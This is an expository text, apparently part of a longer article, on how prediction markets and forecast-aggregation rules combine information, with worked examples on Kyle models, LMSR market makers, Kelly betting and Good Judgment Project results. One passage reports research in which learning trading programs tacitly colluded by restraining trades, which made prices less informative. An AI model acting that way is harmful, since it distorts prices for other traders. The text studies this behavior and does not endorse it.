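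Their prediction market has no noise traders. Traders take turns changing the price, and an automated market maker pays each one according to how much their change improves the forecast. If the measure is squared error, the difference between substitutes and complements is easy to compute. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two traders have separate reports that are each right 80% of the time. The first report lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, an improvement of 0.09. The second lowers it to about 0.118, an improvement of 0.042. Whoever trades first earns more than twice as much, so both traders want to be first.

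A contract on whether a bill will pass both the House and the Senate starts at 25 cents if each vote has an independent 50% chance of success. One trader knows how the House will vote, and another knows how the Senate will vote. The first to trade moves the price to either 0 or 50 cents, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.0625. The second can then move the price to the correct final value, which reduces the error by another 0.125 on average. If the House trader can trade both before and after the Senate trader, who has only one chance to trade and has to use it, the House trader earns more by waiting.

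Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern is general. In every equilibrium, traders reveal what they know as early as they can if their signals are substitutes, and as late as they can if their signals are complements. Both terms are used in a strong sense that covers partial as well as full disclosure. The proofs assume that traders can work out one another's information from the prices. In both cases the final price reflects all the traders' information, because nobody gains by hiding information at their last opportunity to trade. Halfway through trading, however, the price may be a good forecast if the signals are substitutes and a nearly uninformed one if they are complements.

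The distinction also helps explain the Kyle-type results. Under squared error, independent pieces of information that add up are on the border between substitutes and complements, because each removes the same amount of uncertainty whatever a trader already knows. Positive correlation makes them substitutes, and in the table above, information enters the price faster as the correlation rises. Chen and Waggoner found that a market designer cannot always choose a payment rule that turns a given set of signals into substitutes.

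### What a large number of informed traders achieves

Repeated trading can get all the information into the final price while leaving the price inaccurate for most of the market's life. In an earlier draft, Lambert and colleagues (2014) give this as a reason to study many informed traders trading in a single round instead. They prove that the price then approaches the best estimate anyone could make from all the traders' information combined.

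The theorem allows traders to differ widely. Some may know strictly more than others, and individuals may make errors, because these average out within a group. But it requires that each piece of information belong to a whole group of traders and that every group grow without limit. A crowd of 1,000 people who each hold a unique, independent piece does not meet these conditions, and in a single round its price would remove only half the uncertainty. Lambert and colleagues also show that without some restriction on who knows what, the price can be anywhere from fully informative to useless, even if the traders jointly know the value exactly.

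A second requirement is that the traders' and market makers' information must not be enough to predict the noise traders' orders exactly. In the paper's extreme counterexample, noise traders always sell in exact proportion to the contract's value. These sales cancel the insiders' purchases, so total order flow is always zero and the price never moves, however many insiders there are. If noise traders only tend to bet the wrong way, the price still reflects all of the insiders' information.

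The theorem holds because a large group of competing insiders trades almost exactly like a single trader trying to minimize the squared error of the price. Although each insider trades only for profit, they keep trading until the price matches their estimate, because only then is no profit left. According to the paper, this does not require market makers to calculate correctly. In the derivation above, too, the insiders cover N/(N + 1) of the gap for any fixed λ. This matters for markets where a formula sets the price.

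When many traders have one piece of information and only a few have another, the price reflects the widely held piece more fully. Suppose thousands of people have seen a poll and a single trader has a private tip about an unrelated scandal. Lambert and colleagues show that the price moves as if the market makers had also seen the poll, so it reflects all of the information in the poll but only half of the information in the tip. The people who saw the poll earn almost nothing from it, while the trader with the tip earns a monopolist's profit.

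Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, reach a less favorable conclusion about a different market, in which all traders are informed and risk-averse and trade partly to offset risks they already carry. Even with infinitely many traders, this market cannot be both fully informative and perfectly competitive. This result applies mainly to markets on inflation or interest rates, where some traders have such risks.

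### A laboratory test

This is hard to test on a real exchange, where nobody knows how many traders are informed. *The Speed of Information Revelation and Eventual Price Quality in Markets with Insiders* (Bossaerts, Frydman and Ledyard, 2014) compares two theories using laboratory markets with varying numbers of insiders. In the strategic theory, which includes Kyle's model and its extensions, insiders account for how their own orders affect the price, so the speed of revelation depends on how many of them compete. The other theory, noisy rational expectations, describes the prices that hold once traders have drawn the right conclusions from those prices.

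Price movements during trading strongly supported the strategic theory, but final prices fitted the rational-expectations theory better. Competition among insiders therefore seems to be a good guide to how quickly a price improves, but a weaker guide to where it ends up. The experimenters decided who knew what in these markets, so the result doesn't show how many informed traders a real market attracts.

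### Whether informed traders might collude

All of these results assume that insiders compete, but they would earn more if they agreed to trade less. If the four insiders in the running example traded as one and market makers knew it, each would buy 375 contracts and make $56.25, compared with $45 under competition. But an insider who broke the agreement and bought about 940 contracts would make $88, while the other three would make only $35 each. In a single round, nothing deters an insider from cheating. Traders who meet repeatedly can punish a cheat in later rounds, and they may be able to do so without communicating.

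Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this with trading programs that learn from experience. Yang (2025), in slides discussing their paper, describes the setting as a generalized Kyle market that repeats forever, in which each program uses Q-learning. Each program keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action in each situation, and comes to favor the action with the highest estimate. The programs had private information about the asset and could not communicate, but they still learned to trade less on their information, and kept earning more, than they would have under competition. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

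Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. In the first, each program trades with restraint as long as the price behaves as it would if all the programs were doing the same, and switches to aggressive trading when it does not. This works only if cheating can be detected from the price, so it appears only when noise trading is low and many of the other investors pay little attention to information. The second is a flaw in learning, which they call over-pruning. A program that happens to lose money on a few large orders stops placing them, even if they would be profitable on average. Since all the programs learn in the same way, they all end up trading too cautiously. This happens under the other conditions, including those in which punishing cheaters would not work.

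The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argued in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. The distinction matters for the law but not much for the price, which underreacts to information whatever the cause is called. A bigger question is whether the simulations carry over to markets with human traders, newcomers and events that never repeat. A contract on one Super Bowl gives traders few chances to punish each other. Weekly contracts on the same economic statistic, traded by the same few firms, come closer to the simulated market.

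Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, question whether collusion is profitable. In their model, market makers know how heavy noise trading is, while insiders know only that it is equally likely to be heavy or light. This uncertainty raises the insiders' average price impact, so they trade less. Colluding traders cut back much more than competing ones because they consider the full effect of their combined orders. When noise trading turns out to be light, cutting back works against them, because most of the order flow is then informed and market makers infer more from each contract when the insiders' orders are smaller.

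In the running example, their formulas imply that two fully informed insiders make an average of $100 together by colluding and $94 by competing if the standard deviation of noise trading is certain to be 1,000 contracts. If it is equally likely to be about 320 or 1,380 contracts, they make $66 by colluding and $76 by competing. The two strategies pay the same when the possible values are about 570 and 1,300. Noise trading on a celebrity contract can easily vary by more than this, as the rumor about Mark Wahlberg showed, so insiders there have little to gain by colluding. Banerjee and colleagues caution that the learning programs in the simulations face the same kind of uncertainty, so high profits alone do not prove that the programs are colluding.

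Learning programs could also weaken competition without restraining their trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, points out that programs trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may make the same mistakes. Nine insiders who share a correct estimate bring the price 90% of the way to the true value in a single round, and nine programs that share a wrong estimate will bring it 90% of the way to the wrong value if market makers take them for well-informed traders.

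## How a trade sets the price on a real prediction market

Unlike the market in Kyle's model, real prediction markets fill orders one at a time, at prices already on display. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders post these prices in an order book. Many smaller markets, including some run by companies and researchers, set prices with a formula instead. The two systems differ in how much money it takes to move the price and in who loses money when an informed trader profits.

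### Order books

Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook* shows a market in which the lowest offer of YES is 5,010 contracts at 74 cents and the highest bid is for 75,000 contracts at 71 cents. NO therefore costs 29 cents to buy and sells for 26. Polymarket displays a single price, the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, which here would be 72.5 cents, although nobody is offering to trade at that price. If the gap between bid and offer, called the spread, is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade instead.

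Suppose other traders have also offered 10,000 contracts at 75 cents and 20,000 at 76. A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance orders 20,000 contracts at no more than 75 cents. Under Kalshi's rules, an order takes the cheapest offers first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest. The trader therefore buys the 5,010 contracts at 74 cents and then the 10,000 at 75, for $11,207. The order for the remaining 4,990 stays in the book as a bid at 75 cents. The highest bid is now 75 cents and the lowest offer is 76, so the midpoint has risen from 72.5 to 75.5 cents.

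So far, the price has moved without anyone else having to change their opinion. The other traders now decide whether the new price lasts. Trading on Kalshi's order book is anonymous, so they have to judge the buyer by the order. If they think the buyer knew nothing, they sell to the remaining bid and offer more YES at 74 cents, and the price falls back. If they suspect the buyer was informed, they cancel their offers at 76 cents and post higher ones. These revisions serve the same purpose as the inference in Kyle's model, but many people make them separately. Price impact therefore depends on how many contracts are on offer at each price and on how traders revise their quotes after an order, and the exchange's rules don't fix it.

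A market maker who buys YES at 71 cents and NO at 26 has paid 97 cents for a pair that always pays $1. This profit depends on finding customers on both sides, although Kalshi's *Makers and Takers* describes it as guaranteed, and informed traders all want the same side. Suppose they buy YES when it is worth 80 cents and sell it when it is worth 65. The market maker then loses 6 cents on each contract traded with them and makes an average of 1.5 cents on each contract traded with everyone else. If more than one contract in five goes to an informed trader, the market maker loses money and has to widen the spread. From March 2024, Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* worked against wider spreads by requiring participants to quote prices in designated contracts at specified hours.

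Prices can also move without a trade, because market makers can cancel their offers when news breaks. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, observes that spreads widen and cancellations increase around scheduled news, and that quotes jump after surprises. According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, the exchange holds each incoming order in some crypto and finance markets for 250 milliseconds before matching it, which gives market makers time to withdraw offers that have just become too cheap.

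Because traders on Kalshi pay the full price up front, the order for 20,000 contracts ties up almost $15,000. A trader with the same estimate but only $1,000 could buy 1,351 contracts at 74 cents. This would leave 3,659 contracts on offer at that price, and the midpoint would not move unless other traders reacted to the order.

### Automated market makers

An order book is of little use if nobody posts offers. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe a "chicken and egg" problem: traders stay away because there are few others to trade with. Those who do come have a reason not to post offers, since an offer reveals what they think and probably won't be accepted. A program that always quotes a price solves this problem and lets even a single trader's information affect the price.

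The most common formula for such a program is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, presents as a cross between a betting market and a rule for rewarding individual forecasters. The program keeps count of the YES shares (q₁) and NO shares (q₂) that traders hold, and calculates a cost function:

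C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of YES is the slope of C, which is the cost per share of a very small purchase:

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The operator chooses the liquidity parameter b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. At a price of p, each share moves the price by p(1 − p)/b. With b = 150, it takes about 6 shares to move the price by a cent from 50 cents, and about 9 from 80 cents.

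*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* describes a market on world events that used this value of b and gave each trader 1,000 points. Suppose a winning share pays 1 point. Before anyone trades, the price is 0.50 and C is 150 ln 2, or 104.0. A trader who believes the probability is 0.80 buys YES until the price reaches 0.80, which takes 150 ln 4, or about 208 shares. C rises to 150 ln 5, or 241.4, so the trader pays the difference, 137.4 points. If the trader is right about the probability, the shares are worth 166.4 points on average, so the expected gain is about 29 points.

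Kyle's insider would stop halfway in a single round, but an LMSR charges for each share separately along the curve, so this trader keeps buying until the next share costs 0.80. The trader expects to gain 29 points but has a 20% chance of losing all 137. A trader with less money has to stop earlier.

| Points to spend | Shares bought | Final price | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46 | 0.58 | 12 |
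| 50 | 87 | 0.64 | 20 |
| 100 | 159 | 0.74 | 28 |
| 137.4 or more | 208 | 0.80 | 29 |

A trader's influence on the price depends on money as well as knowledge. With only 50 points, the trader still expects to make more than two thirds of the full profit, because the first shares are the cheapest, but moves the price only to 0.64, less than half the distance to 0.80. Someone who wrongly believes that the probability is 0.30 could then push the price down to 0.30 by spending 114 points on NO.

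The operators of the field market chose b and the endowment so that traders could move the price to their estimates. A trader who spent all 1,000 points on one contract could have raised its price from 0.50 to above 0.999. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* also examines four sets of LMSR markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate, where budgets were much smaller relative to b. Traders in those markets moved prices only part of the way toward their estimates.

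### How the formula differs from Kyle's market maker

Kyle's market makers infer the contract's value from order flow, but an LMSR does not. Its operator fixes the response to trades in advance by choosing b, though Hanson calls this response an "inference rule" because buying suggests that the price is too low. An order of a given size has the same effect whether it comes from an expert or a fan, and whether noise trading is light or heavy. If uninformed traders buy 1,000 more shares than they sell in a market with b = 150, the price goes from 0.50 to 0.999 and stays there until someone with a better estimate trades against it.

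The other difference is that the operator of an LMSR expects to lose money, whereas Kyle's market makers break even. If the trader in the example makes the only trade and the event happens, the operator collects 137.4 points, pays out 207.9, and loses 70.5. Hanson showed that the loss depends only on the first and last prices, not on the number of trades in between. In a market that opens at 0.50, the loss cannot exceed b ln 2, which is 104 points here. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that such a limit holds even if traders are perfectly informed. Chen and Pennock regard the loss as the cost of gathering information. Because of this subsidy, an informed trader can expect a profit even without noise traders.

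A deep market needs a large subsidy. For an LMSR to absorb 5,010 contracts for each cent of price movement near 74 cents, b would have to be about 96,000. If the contracts paid in dollars and the market opened at 50 cents, the operator could lose almost $67,000 on one question. In an order book, the traders who post offers carry this risk. Chen and Pennock also proved that for any fixed limit on losses, no formula in the broad class they study can be deeper than another at every price, so an operator can only choose where to put the depth, for example near 50 cents or near the extremes.

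### What the price means when traders disagree

If every trader could afford to move an LMSR's price to their own estimate and was willing to take the risk, the price would be the last trader's estimate. When funds are limited, the price reflects a mixture of traders' estimates, and economists have disagreed about what that mixture is.

Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* describes an extreme case in which traders stake everything they have. The price of YES then equals the share of the money held by traders who think YES is worth more than its price. At 33 cents, those traders hold a third of the money, but the price does not show how much more they think YES is worth.

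If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the mean belief can therefore be anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At 33 cents, the range is 11% to 55%. The mean is close to 11% if two thirds of the traders are sure that the event will not happen and the others think the probability is barely above 33%. It is close to 55% if one third are sure that the event will happen and the others put the probability just below 33%. The range is 25% to 75% at 50 cents and 0.25% to 9.75% at 5 cents.

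Wolfers and Zitzewitz, whose formula for cautious traders makes the price equal to the mean belief, called Manski's model a worst case and compared it with data. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's reelection traded at 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. They calculated the mean belief that would fit both figures under various assumptions about attitudes to risk and the spread of opinion. The results ranged from 54% to 59%, even when they assumed that traders staked everything. But the calculation also assumes that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, and the gap between price and mean belief tends to be small when the price is near 50 cents.

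Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used a contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning professional football games. Market prices for these games were generally close to the players' mean or median estimate. Where they differed, the prices were farther from 50 cents, as expected if traders are more cautious than the formula assumes. Very cautious traders bet heavily only when they strongly disagree with the price, so people with extreme beliefs have more influence on it. This supports Wolfers and Zitzewitz's view over Manski's, though the players were not necessarily the people trading, and the comparison excludes the 40% of players who often gave estimates of 0 or 100%.

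In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that the price is a budget-weighted mean of traders' beliefs if they all have logarithmic utility. He concluded that in general the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, found a similar result for risk-averse traders who trade repeatedly with an automated market maker. For one common form of risk aversion, the price converges to the geometric mean of their beliefs. For another, it depends on each trader's wealth and risk aversion, and the order of trading makes little difference when there are many traders.

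The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal the mean belief. This is a fair reply, since Kyle's insider improves the price by moving it away from what most traders believe. But Manski's result matters to anyone who defends a price as the average opinion of a crowd. And if the price is a mean belief weighted by wealth, its accuracy depends on whether the better forecasters have more money.

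### How wealth moves to better forecasters

Beygelzimer and colleagues studied how this wealth changes over a series of bets. Their traders follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth and is equivalent to having logarithmic utility. If the price is π and a trader believes the event has probability q, the trader stakes (q − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth on YES when q is higher than π, or (π − q)/π on NO when q is lower. The price is again the wealth-weighted mean belief. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/π, and if it does not, by (1 − q)/(1 − π).

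Suppose traders A and B have $100 each and bet on two separate events. A gives each event an 80% chance and B gives each 40%. The first price is 60 cents. A stakes half their money and B a third, which buys each 83.3 contracts. Both events happen.

| Event | Price (cents) | A's stake | B's stake | A's wealth afterward | B's wealth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $50.00 | $33.33 | $133.33 | $66.67 |
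| 2 | 66.7 | $53.33 | $26.67 | $160.00 | $40.00 |

The second price is closer to A's estimate, although neither trader has changed their mind. If the two bet on a third event with the same beliefs, the price will be 72 cents. A's share of the money has gone from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. Bayes' rule would give the same probabilities that A is the one who is right, if each trader had an equal chance at the start. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, and the price closely followed the event's frequency so far.

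A market therefore gives some people more weight than others. These weights come from the wealth that traders have kept and the stakes they choose, whereas in schemes that average forecasts, a designer sets them. Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this multiplies their weight by the same fraction. If B had staked half the recommended amount on the first event, the price would have been 66.7 cents, the same as after A's first win. Caution is useful if the less informed traders are the cautious ones, but an ignorant trader who is confident gets full weight, at least until accumulated losses reduce their wealth.

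Luck can also move money to the less accurate trader. Even if A's 80% is exactly right, the first event has a one in five chance of not happening. If it doesn't happen, A has $50 and B has $150, and the next price is 50 cents, farther from the truth than before.

Luck matters less over a long series of events. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which is −ln of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. They prove that the market's total log loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6 for the whole series. That is negligible when spread over 1,000 events, but over five it is up to 0.92 per event, which is more than the loss of 0.69 per event from always forecasting 50%.

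Suppose one trader in 100 knows that each event in a series has a 60% chance, while the other 99 always say 50%, and all start with equal wealth. The informed trader typically needs about 228 events to acquire half of the money, which would take more than four years with weekly contracts. If the true chance is 80%, it takes about 24 events.

Few real traders have an advantage that lasts this long. In the field market with b = 150, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* identifies likely informed traders by whether they push the price back when it moves away from their last trade. The trader who pushed back most often did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others, perhaps because the questions ranged from geopolitics to epidemics and knowledge of one subject does not carry over to another. Money won on elections can therefore give weight to a poor forecast about a disease. Newcomers also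 bring money they earned elsewhere, which gives their forecasts weight immediately. On a contract such as whether Bezos will attend the Super Bowl, many bettors have no record in similar markets, so their weight depends mostly on how much money they bring and how confident they are.

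## Averaging forecasts and the problem of choosing whose count

In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities instead of trading, and the organizer uses a formula to combine them into a single forecast. The simplest formula is the mean, which counts everyone equally, whereas a trader's influence on a market price depends on how much money the trader has and how much of it they stake.

### What averaging removes

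Suppose the errors of n forecasters each have variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The error of the mean then has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term containing n comes from forecasters' separate mistakes and shrinks as the crowd grows. The other term, s²r, comes from mistakes they share because they read the same news or heard the same rumor, and adding forecasters does not reduce it. If r is zero, the formula gives the square-root rule behind the wisdom-of-the-crowd explanation. The table shows the effect of a modest correlation when individual errors are typically 20 percentage points.

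| Forecasters | Typical error of the mean, r = 0 (points) | Typical error of the mean, r = 0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 11.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the first ten forecasts provides most of the possible improvement, and adding another 990 reduces the mean's typical error by only 1.2 points. The mean of four independent forecasts would have a typical error of 10 points, which is lower than that of a crowd of any size with this correlation.

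The formula also assumes that everyone is equally good at forecasting. If only a few people know something, averaging dilutes their knowledge. Suppose five people have good reason to give an event a 90% chance, and 95 others have no idea and say 50%. The mean is 52%. If 995 others say 50%, the mean is 50.2%. The others' errors don't cancel out, because they all give the same answer.

If 90% is the right figure, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and a forecast of 50% has one of 0.25. The mean forecast of the 100 people scores 0.234, so it achieves about a tenth of the improvement that the five could have provided. The mean of the 1,000 achieves a hundredth of it. The median forecast is 50% in both crowds, so it scores 0.25 and provides no improvement.

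*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that uninformed and malicious forecasters can distort an equally weighted mean. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* defends the simple mean as a reasonable choice when the organizer knows little about the forecasters. These positions are compatible because an organizer who can't tell which forecasters are informed has no better weights to use.

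A market could have the same problem. If all 100 people had equal wealth and traded on these beliefs in the way Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, the price would also be 52 cents. But people who know they have no idea can stay out, and then they don't keep the price near 50 cents.

### Rules for finding the informed

One remedy is to weight people by past accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, developed such weights for a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One version gave each forecaster a score from 0.1 to 1 for accuracy on resolved questions and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst. If the five informed people in the example had the best records and everyone else had the worst, the weighted mean would be 89.9% in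 the crowd of 100 and 89.2% in the crowd of 1,000. If nobody had a record, the weighted mean would be no better than the simple mean.

In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, estimates that building a record takes about twenty questions. Luck still matters a lot after 20 yes-or-no questions. Someone who is right 70% of the time will be ahead of someone who is right 60% of the time in only about seven cases out of ten. The weights also assume that people who did well on earlier questions know something about the new one.

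Another weakness of past accuracy is that it rewards people for being right when everyone else was right too. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen instead measure a person's contribution by how much worse the crowd's forecast gets without them. Suppose four people say 50%, one says 90%, and the event happens. The mean is 58%, for a squared error of 0.176. Without the person who said 90%, the error would have been 0.25, so that person improved the forecast by 0.074. Without one of the others, the mean would have been 60% and the error 0.16, so each of them made the forecast worse by 0.016. If all five had said 90%, removing any one of them would have left the mean unchanged, so each person's contribution would have been zero.

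Budescu and Chen average these contributions over past questions, drop everyone whose average isn't positive, and weight the rest by their contribution. They tested the method on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events, where it beat an unweighted average. Chen's *Contribution weighted model* describes it as giving weight to people who have knowledge "against the crowd", and reports that it works best when the crowd has some expertise from training or teamwork. Like accuracy weights, the method needs resolved questions, and over a short series it can weight a lucky contrarian as if they were an expert.

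An organizer can also average only a few good forecasters. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, review evidence that the average of the top five people, ranked on a set of relevant questions, is accurate in many domains. By the formula for the mean's error, if the selected five have typical errors of 15 points instead of 20 and the correlation is still 0.3, their mean has a typical error of 9.9 points. An unlimited crowd of the original forecasters can't do better than 11.

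Mellers and colleagues also describe a way to select forecasters before any question has resolved, which is to choose those whose answers are closest to the crowd's aggregate. These forecasters were among the most accurate. The method works when the crowd as a whole is well informed and the outliers are careless. In the diluted crowd of 100, it would pick the wrong people, because the uninformed are 2 points from the mean and the informed are 38 points away.

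### Pushing the average away from 50%

Even if everyone is informed, the mean forecast is often too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each sees a different report that is right 80% of the time. If both reports favor the event, both forecasters say 80%, so the mean is 80%. Someone who had read both reports would say 94%. More generally, Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that no weighted average of differing forecasts is optimal, because averaging doesn't combine the information behind them.

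The usual correction, called extremizing, moves the average p away from 50%:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The exponent a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, which is exactly right for two forecasters with separate reports. If both had read the same report, 80% would already have been right and the correction would have made the forecast overconfident. The organizer therefore has to know how much information the forecasters share. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts from a large group of people who worked alone needed heavy extremizing, and that forecasts from teams of about 15, who shared information, needed less. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters, the project's name for the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year, needed none.

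An exponent chosen on past data can fail badly on a question where the overlap is unusual. If everyone in a poll had believed the rumor about Mark Wahlberg and said 77%, extremizing with a = 2 would have produced a forecast of 92% for something that didn't happen. Extremizing also doesn't undo dilution. Moving the mean of the 100 people from 52% to 90% takes an exponent of about 27, which would turn an average of 55% on another question into 99.6%. The crowd of 1,000 would need an exponent of about 275.

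| Rule | Five informed among 100 | Five informed among 1,000 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52% | 50.2% | Everyone is equally informed |
| Median | 50% | 50% | At least half the crowd is informed |
| Mean of the five closest to the crowd's mean | 50% | 50% | The crowd as a whole is informed |
| Mean, extremized with a = 2 | 54% | 50.4% | People have separate evidence |
| Accuracy weights, if the five have the best records and the rest the worst | 89.9% | 89.2% | Past accuracy carries over to this question |

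### Asking people what others will say

The "surprisingly popular" method needs no track records. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 people say whether a bill will pass. Sixty say "yes" and predict that 90% of the others will agree. The other 40 say "no" because they have learned that the bill's sponsor is about to withdraw it. They realize that few people have heard the news, so they predict that 70% will say "yes". The average prediction is 82% "yes", but only 60% say "yes", so the method selects "no" despite the majority.

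The informed people must know what the uninformed believe, and there must be enough of them to noticeably change the count. If five people in 100 know the answer and the others guess at random, the expected share of correct answers rises from 50% to 52.5%, but chance alone typically moves that share by about 5 points.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports a test of the method on 110 election races. The method picked the winner in 80.0% of them, a simple majority vote in 79.1%, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which combines polls, in 86.4%. The method's accuracy rose to 82.7% when the researchers used only participants who had done well on an objective measure of expertise, and fell to 71.8% when they used only people who considered themselves experts. Elections may be a poor case for the method, since voters who follow the same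 public polls know little that others don't.

### Whether a market avoids the choice

*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* argues that all such rules are limited because whoever chooses the weights has to predict who will be informed, even if the weights change as results come in. Neither a market's operator nor the people who read its price have to make that prediction, provided that some traders are informed and compete for profit. Mellers and colleagues likewise classify prediction markets as a method that needs no data on past performance.

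Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) make this idea precise in *Condorcet Markets*. In their model, each person receives an independent signal about which of two outcomes is correct and knows the probability q that the signal is right. If the two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, the best possible vote weights each person in proportion to ln(q/(1 − q)). An organizer needs to know everyone's q to run this vote, whereas traders in a market act on their own q without telling anyone.

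Suppose one specialist whose signal is right 90% of the time favors YES, and five people whose signals are right 60% of the time favor NO. The ideal weights are 2.20 for the specialist and 0.41 for each of the others, who total 2.03, so YES narrowly wins, with a 54% chance under Bayes' rule. A simple vote would go five to one for NO. If the six trade with equal wealth and follow the Kelly rule, the price of YES is their mean belief, 48 cents. This is much closer to the right answer than the vote is, but still slightly favors NO. Airiau and colleagues prove that such a market always favors the same outcome as a vote with weights proportional to q − 0.5, where q is the probability that a person's signal is right. They also show how a market could in principle match the ideal weights.

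These results depend on traders knowing how good their own information is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that people in the Good Judgment Project's polls who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than others. In follow-up research, Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet large or small amounts. In the test on election races, self-described experts did better individually, with 68.2% of their predictions correct compared with 60.8% for all participants. But their majority vote was right in 77.3% of races, slightly less often than the vote of the whole sample.

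A market operator therefore doesn't have to decide who is informed, but the price still depends on the assumption that the people with the most money and confidence tend to be the best informed. Many play-money markets start everyone with the same balance, which gives traders equal weights until profits and losses accumulate. Experiments can test whether this works better than weights chosen by a designer.

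### Markets against polls in a forecasting tournament

One such comparison comes from forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) tried several ways of combining survey answers and measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it did not). The simple mean had an error of 0.422 and the median 0.412. Giving more weight to people whose answers varied more from study to study, on the theory that they were better at telling good studies from bad ones, gave 0.407. Rounding each answer to yes or no and counting the votes gave 0.39. The final market price had a lower error than all of these. None of the rules used past accuracy, so the market was not tested against the best polling methods.

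The strongest evidence for polls comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Atanasov, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to a prediction market or a poll so that the groups would not differ in ability. The market used an order book and ranked traders by earnings. Poll participants worked alone or in teams, updated their probabilities over time, and competed on Brier scores. Each season lasted ten months, teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers moved superforecasters out of the experiment when a season ended (Berger, *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets*, 2017).

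In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, mostly by extremizing it. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent. The advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

So a designer's weights can beat a market's, at least with several hundred forecasters who answer many questions on related subjects. But team members also discussed the questions and shared news, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Both the teamwork and the formula seem to matter. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects figures from Tetlock in which markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%. This fits the published result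 if, as seems likely, Tetlock was comparing the market with team forecasts before the full formula was applied.

The choice of formula also mattered in a comparison with professional intelligence analysts, who traded on similar questions in a classified prediction market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) says that the common claim that superforecasters beat these analysts by 30% comes from applying the project's best formula to a broader pool of forecasters, and that the formula accounts for part of the margin. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, and the project's own market did about as well as the analysts'. The researchers picked the best formula after seeing the results, which would normally be a serious objection, but several others came within 2% of it.

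The markets in these experiments may also have been weaker than necessary. Traders played for rankings, not money, and Atanasov concedes that real stakes and thousands of participants might have improved the prices. Some of the more obscure questions may have had too few traders for an order book to work well. Healy and colleagues (2010) likewise found in *Prediction markets* that a poll repeated over several rounds beat an order-book market in laboratory experiments with complex information and few traders.

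### Elite forecasters

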